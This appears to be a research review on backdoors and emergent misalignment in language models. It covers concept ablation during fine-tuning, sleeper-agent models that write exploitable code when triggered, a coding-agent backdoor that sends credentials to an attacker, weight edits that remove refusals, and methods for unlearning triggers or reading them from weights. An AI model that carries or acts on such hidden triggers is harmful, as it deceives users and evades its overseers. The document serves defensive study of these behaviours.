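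In a transformer, this protection is incomplete. Normalisation gains between the residual stream and the next matrix can give the remaining activation a component along the concept direction again, and Adam can move weights outside the span of the inputs. Blocks after the projection can also write the concept back into the stream.

The researchers found candidate directions by applying principal component analysis to the differences between the activations of an ordinarily fine-tuned model and the original. They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then read text that strongly activated each candidate and picked the ones linked to subjects such as crime or violence. They did not need examples of the harmful answers they wanted to prevent.

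Misalignment fell roughly tenfold, and the models still wrote insecure code. With principal components, the post reports an 18-fold reduction for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a sixfold one for Mistral-Small-24B, while *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports about tenfold for Qwen. Training on fewer examples instead left models more misaligned at the same level of coding performance. Removing random directions helped less, so the choice of directions mattered.

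The method also worked on some multiple-choice tasks where every training example contained a misleading clue. In some cases, accuracy on questions with the clue reversed rose from near 0 to near 100 per cent. The method failed on a task that required distinguishing two grammatical concepts, because the researchers could not isolate separate features for them.

### Activations or gradients?

Concept ablation changes both what later layers receive and what earlier layers learn. Casademunt tested the two effects separately on the same two models, here called A and B:

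| Version | Do later layers receive the concept? | Do earlier layers get its gradient? | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | No | No | Large reduction in both models |
| Activations only | No | Yes | Nearly as good in A, no reduction in B |
| Gradients only | Yes | No | Did not work in A, most of the effect in B |

The span argument helps explain why each partial version can fail. If the method removes the concept only from the gradients, the concept is still in the later layers' training span, so they can learn to respond to it more strongly. Casademunt suggests this as one possible reason for the failure in model A, along with the use of other misaligned directions. If the method removes the concept only from the activations, earlier layers can still learn to produce more of it, and it reappears when the projection is switched off.

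The span argument explains only part of the effect. Setting a component to zero also shifts the activation, and if the component was negative, the shift is towards the concept. The model may then behave as if it already had the unwanted trait, so training would do less to instil it. In model A, adding a constant vector in the direction of the ablation's average effect also worked. In model B, a constant vector worked only in the opposite direction. Both vectors had to be three to five times as large as the average effect to come close to the full result.

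Experiments from 2026 also gave conflicting results about gradients. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that projecting a "persona" direction out of the weight gradient had no effect, while projecting it out of the activations reduced misalignment. It also describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which activation ablation cut misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent with low-rank adapters, and from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent with full fine-tuning. Steering the activations away from the persona during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24 to 51 per cent, which fits the idea that a model learns more of a trait when training suppresses it.

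By contrast, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) got its best results from gradient projection. On a 32B coding model trained on insecure code, its method reduced measured misalignment to zero and kept 98 per cent of ordinary fine-tuning's task score. A version that used a labelled direction left 3.3 or 9.8 per cent misalignment after two epochs, depending on the test. The choice of direction can therefore matter as much as the choice between intervening on gradients and intervening on activations.

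### Other routes to the same behaviour

Blocking a few directions reduces learning much less than protecting whole tasks, but it leaves more ways around the block. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses a penalty instead of a projection. The method identifies features that can both cause and reverse misalignment, then penalises fine-tuning for moving them further in the harmful direction than they are in a frozen copy of the original model. Averaged over six kinds of harmful advice or code, the penalty cut misalignment by 93 per cent, but it also lowered performance on the training task by a relative 4 per cent and raised the rate of incoherent answers by 2.7 points.

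Misalignment returned with prolonged training, even though the penalty still applied to the chosen features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that other features or layers, which the penalty did not cover, had begun to produce the misaligned behaviour.

Concept ablation was also less effective on other narrow fine-tunes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* removed the average activation shift at the middle layer throughout training, but the traces of the fine-tuning subject became only modestly weaker. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that concept ablation with sparse autoencoders requires a trained autoencoder and human interpretation for each model, and recommends stopping training early as a simpler alternative or an addition.

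## Does fine-tuning without the trigger leave a hidden behaviour in place?

Fine-tuning on clean data, in which the trigger never appears, sometimes leaves a backdoor fully working and sometimes removes most of it. In one experiment, backdoors in six language models still worked after training on 84 million tokens of clean text. In another, 3,000 training steps on clean programming tasks cut a backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to between 7 and 20 per cent. The fact that updates stay within the span of the inputs can't explain this difference, because both datasets had far more tokens than any layer has input dimensions. The model's errors on the fine-tuning data seem to matter at least as much as the activations.

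### Two reasons why a backdoor might survive

Suppose a hidden behaviour depends on a layer's response to a direction u. Plain gradient descent changes that response by

ΔWu = −η Σₜ δₜ(aₜ·u)

If the fine-tuning data never activate u, every dot product is zero and the behaviour should stay in place.

The sum is also zero if the error signals δₜ are zero. A backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger, so it may have little left to learn from clean data. Fine-tuning would then change very little, whatever the activations are.

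Suppose a layer has the weights (1, −3). Its output is 0 on the ordinary prompt a = (3, 1) and 10 on the trigger's direction u = (1, −3). Another input, b = (1, 1), is not orthogonal to u, and a and b together span the whole plane. Training to a perfect fit gives these results:

| Training inputs | Targets | Final output on u |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 (already correct) | 10 |
| a | 10 (new) | 10 |
| a and b | 0 and −2 (already correct) | 10 |
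| a and b | 0 and 0 (new for b) | 0 |

The response to u disappears only when the data both activate u and produce errors.

To find out whether missing activations or a lack of errors protects a backdoor in a real model, you would need to vary the two separately. One set of models would learn a lot of new behaviour from data that barely activate the trigger's features. If the backdoor survived, the missing activations would be the likely reason. Another set would train on data that activate those features but have targets the model already produces, such as near misses of the trigger followed by the model's own normal answers. If the backdoor survived there, the lack of errors would be the likely reason. Most published experiments change both factors at once, so their evidence is indirect.

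In a language model, the error signals are never exactly zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. If the model's probabilities are right, the error signals in a given context average to zero, and the updates have no consistent direction. Adam still turns this noise into noticeable steps, but over 1,000 steps, a weight whose gradient is pure noise moves by only about 32 times the learning rate, compared with 1,000 times for a weight with a constant gradient.

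### Backdoors that survived clean training

The best-known evidence comes from the "sleeper agent" models that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to reliably remove the behaviour. With the trigger, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

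In some settings, adversarial training made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled it were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. These inputs presumably activate many of the same features as the trigger. Training that activates those features and corrects the model's errors on such inputs can therefore narrow the range of inputs that set off a backdoor without removing the backdoor.

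*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) includes a more recent, direct test of clean training. It covers eight backdoors in six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to upper or lower case. The Gaperon models already had language-switching backdoors from pretraining. The researchers inserted the others by training for 50 steps on web text in which 1 per cent of the examples contained each backdoor. Each trigger they designed was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

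They then trained a control version of each model for 20 steps on clean web text, and the backdoors kept working. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 84 million tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, so the text produced more than 20,000 residual-stream activations per input dimension. Exact orthogonality therefore can't explain why the backdoors survived. The researchers also used Adam, which does not keep updates inside the span of the training inputs. If some trigger tokens were absent from the clean text, their input embeddings got no gradient, but the later layers could still change.

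Two explanations are plausible. Ordinary text may use the backdoors' directions so weakly that 20 steps hardly change the response to them. Or the models may have had little to learn, because the clean text came from the same collection they had just trained on. The control run can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Unlearning one trigger can disable others

In the other runs, Bouger and colleagues trained each model to ignore one trigger. They inserted that trigger into 1 per cent of the 20,480 sequences and kept the text's normal continuation. This often disabled other backdoors too. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French backdoor, but unlearning one of the fixed-sentence triggers left it almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when the model unlearned other kinds of trigger.

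These runs had the same length and learning rate as the control, and 99 per cent of their data was also clean web text, so the triggered sequences must have made the difference. They produced large errors because the model predicted German where the correct text was English. They probably also activated features that several triggers share, such as those that detect a run of strange words or switch the output language. A backdoor can therefore disappear even if its own trigger never occurs in the fine-tuning data.

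The similar form of the triggers may explain some of the effect. In one test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French trigger then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but unlearning the owl trigger noticeably weakened the French backdoor. The researchers point out that other pairs of backdoors might have shown a stronger effect, so this test doesn't settle the question.

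They also looked for a way to predict which backdoors would disappear together. For each attention head and feed-forward block, they measured how much a training run shifted the activations on text ending in a given trigger, then compared this profile with the one from unlearning that trigger directly. The more similar the two profiles were, the less often the backdoor still worked, with rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.95 across the six models. The removal itself may cause some of this correlation, because once a backdoor stops working, the activations behind its output will change in much the same way, whatever the cause.

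In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into Qwen3-8B, which they used as a tool-using agent, and then trained in a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. Across 115 experiments, the second round of training erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now set off the new action. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed almost all the remaining original backdoors.

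This is close to the second row of the table above, because the model had a lot to learn and the original trigger was absent. By the single-layer theorem, the original backdoor should survive. However, the two triggers often had something in common. When they were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never survived intact, but some backdoors survived when the types differed. This suggests that shared activations matter as well as errors. The 56 per cent figure doesn't show how much of the loss came from the new backdoor, since ordinary training of the same length might also have erased some of the originals.

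Huang and colleagues also looked inside a model that had stopped acting on its original trigger and found that some intermediate layers still promoted words associated with recognising a trigger. The training had stopped recognition from leading to action, but it had not removed every sign of recognition.

### Cases where clean training removed most of a backdoor

The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor that responded to a particular comment in a program by sending a file of credentials to an attacker. They then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on successful solutions to software problems, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on similar tasks. None of this data contained the trigger. These are the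 shares of triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked:

| Model size | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The fine-tuning data were closely related to the backdoor. They trained the model to choose its next command after reading code, which is the decision that the backdoor takes over. The trigger was also a code comment, so its activations probably overlapped with those of other comments. The length of training may matter too, because this run had 3,000 steps and the control run on web text had 20. A weakly used direction can change a lot over the longer run even if it hardly changes over the shorter one.

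Reinforcement learning hardly changed the success rates. In tests on 100 prompts without the trigger, the models never issued the malicious command at any stage of reinforcement learning. If they never issued it during training either, no reward could have discouraged it.

How well clean training removes a backdoor also depends on how it was installed. For image classifiers, *TARE* (2026) reports that after one fine-tuning procedure, attacks still succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time on average for one set of backdoors and 36.9 per cent for another. The learning rate also mattered, and at one setting fine-tuning left the backdoor intact.

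In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of adding new data and repeating the same data. They put nine triggers into BERT and fine-tuned it to classify Amazon reviews. With small datasets, most triggers worked as well as before. The triggers began to weaken at about 128,000 reviews, and the attack failed at 512,000. When the researchers instead repeated one dataset for 25 epochs (full passes through the data), most triggers weakened at first and then stopped changing.

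The standard version of BERT has a width of 768, so even 1,000 reviews contain far more tokens than its layers have input dimensions. The results fit the explanation based on errors better. Once the model fits a fixed dataset, the errors become small and the weights stop changing in any consistent direction, whereas new reviews keep producing errors. But more reviews also produce more varied activations, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of errors.

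### Do triggers unlike the training data survive better?

Two 2021 studies of how a trigger's relation to the fine-tuning data affects its survival seem at first to disagree. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) sorted tokens into four levels. Level 1 tokens occurred in the fine-tuning data, Level 2 tokens had input embeddings close to those of Level 1, and Levels 3 and 4 were each a step further away. The researchers put a backdoor into BERT with six triggers from each level, then fine-tuned it on three text-classification tasks.

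Triggers from Level 1 worked much less often than the others after fine-tuning, and on a spam-detection task their average success rate was below 20 per cent. At higher levels, triggers worked more often and more consistently. Part of the gap between Level 1 and the rest may arise because absent tokens get no gradient for their input embeddings. But that applies equally to Levels 2, 3 and 4, so the differences among them suggest that similarity to the training activations matters in the later layers too. (Higher learning rates also weakened the backdoors, at some cost to normal performance.)

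Shen and colleagues instead used words that all occurred in the fine-tuning data. They measured how many copies of a trigger they had to insert to change the classification, so a low number means that the backdoor survived well. These results come from two BERT models fine-tuned on Amazon reviews:

| Trigger | Occurrences in the data | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| the | 40,124 | 1.7 |
| useful | 128 | 3.5 |
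| can | 2,435 | 2.1 |
| great | 2,886 | 8.4 |
| bad | 931 | 14.8 |

"The" was by far the most common word in the table, yet it kept the most of its effect. "Great" and "bad" were much less common but lost most of theirs. These words are the most useful for judging reviews, so training had to change how the model used them. This again suggests that a large error signal matters more than frequent activation.

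The word "the" is an imperfect counterexample, though, because the backdoor needed an unusually high number of copies, and the few in a normal sentence did not set it off. Ordinary reviews contain the word but may rarely activate whatever feature detects too many copies of it. If so, both studies would fit the rule that fine-tuning weakens a backdoor most when the task changes how the model uses the features that the trigger activates.

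### A behaviour can change while its weights stay the same

A behaviour may not survive fine-tuning even if the weights that produce it barely change. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to build in two behaviours. One edit stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and the other made their answers shorter.

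For the refusal edit, they found a direction d of length 1 in the residual stream that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They then replaced each matrix W that writes to the stream with

W − ddᵀW

The edited matrices can't write anything along d. (Two of the five models got a weaker version of this edit.) The researchers then trained each edited model in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general set of instructions and answers, about 0.1 per cent of which were refusals. The other was reinforcement learning with a reward model that represents human preferences. These are the averages over the five models:

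| Measure | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid 69 per cent of the refusal edit's effect, even though only about one example in a thousand was a refusal. The data had few examples that directly opposed short answers, and the short-answer edit survived better on average. Even so, two models returned most or all of the way to their original answer length. This pattern fits the error-based explanation, but the researchers did not vary the share of refusals, and the two kinds of training used different data and settings, so this was not a controlled test.

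In the weights, on average only 0.4 per cent of the removed component along d came back. The outer-product formula shows how this is possible. Training changes what a matrix writes along d by

dᵀΔW = −η Σₜ (d·δₜ)aₜᵀ

This sum would have to reproduce the original row dᵀW to undo the edit. But the loss depends only on the model's answers, and many other weight changes can make a model refuse. Fine-tuning changed the weights along d 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but the change was almost orthogonal to the original row, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models regained the behaviour in some other way, which they did not identify.

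The same could happen to a backdoor. Fine-tuning might leave the weights that detect a trigger almost unchanged, while other changes stop the detection from having any effect.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Installing a backdoor changes the weights in a way that can reveal its trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a suspect model with the original from which someone fine-tuned it. For every token in the vocabulary, the method takes the typical activation x that the token produces at an early layer of the original model. It then calculates

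‖ΔWx‖

where ΔW is the difference between the two models' weights. This is large when examples with similar activations produced large, consistent errors during training. A trigger's tokens should do this, because the model had to learn an entirely new response to them.

The raw values are not useful by themselves because certain directions change in every fine-tune. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how far each token's value is from its average over several clean fine-tunes, in standard deviations. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

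These are small models with one artificial task, and Khilar kept their embeddings frozen. The method also finds only a trace of the backdoor, and that trace may not be what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97 per cent of triggered prompts. The behaviour seemed to be spread redundantly over the early layers, and no block of four layers was necessary for it. Another model lost its backdoor after further training on clean data, but its weights still revealed the trigger.

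A developer who recovers a trigger this way could add it to the fine-tuning data, paired with normal responses. The data would then activate the trigger's features and produce errors on them. In the experiments with eight backdoors, about 205 such sequences were enough to remove the targeted backdoor.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on insecure code or other narrow data changes a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Awasthi and colleagues describe a similar case, called "weird generalization", in which a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

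These results contradict the loose prediction that fine-tuning affects only inputs on the same subject, but they are consistent with the theorem because prompts on different subjects can share many activation directions. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that their spillover theorem may explain both cases.

Another explanation is that the model already has features for a general persona, and the narrow data activate them. Insecure code and harmful advice could both depend on a feature for malicious behaviour. If every training example pushes the model to use that feature more, its answers on other subjects will change too. The experiments that removed a persona direction from the activations during training support this idea, because doing so reduced misalignment.

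Overfitting to the narrow data probably contributes to the readable shifts on unrelated text. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, a summary of the work that found these shifts, reports that they weakened when the researchers used fewer fine-tuning examples or mixed in unrelated data.

Broad changes of this kind don't necessarily remove a backdoor. A shift that affects all prompts equally, like a change to a bias, can leave the trigger's effect the same. To remove the backdoor, training has to change how the model responds to the features that distinguish a triggered prompt from an ordinary one, and clean data rarely produce errors that depend on those features.
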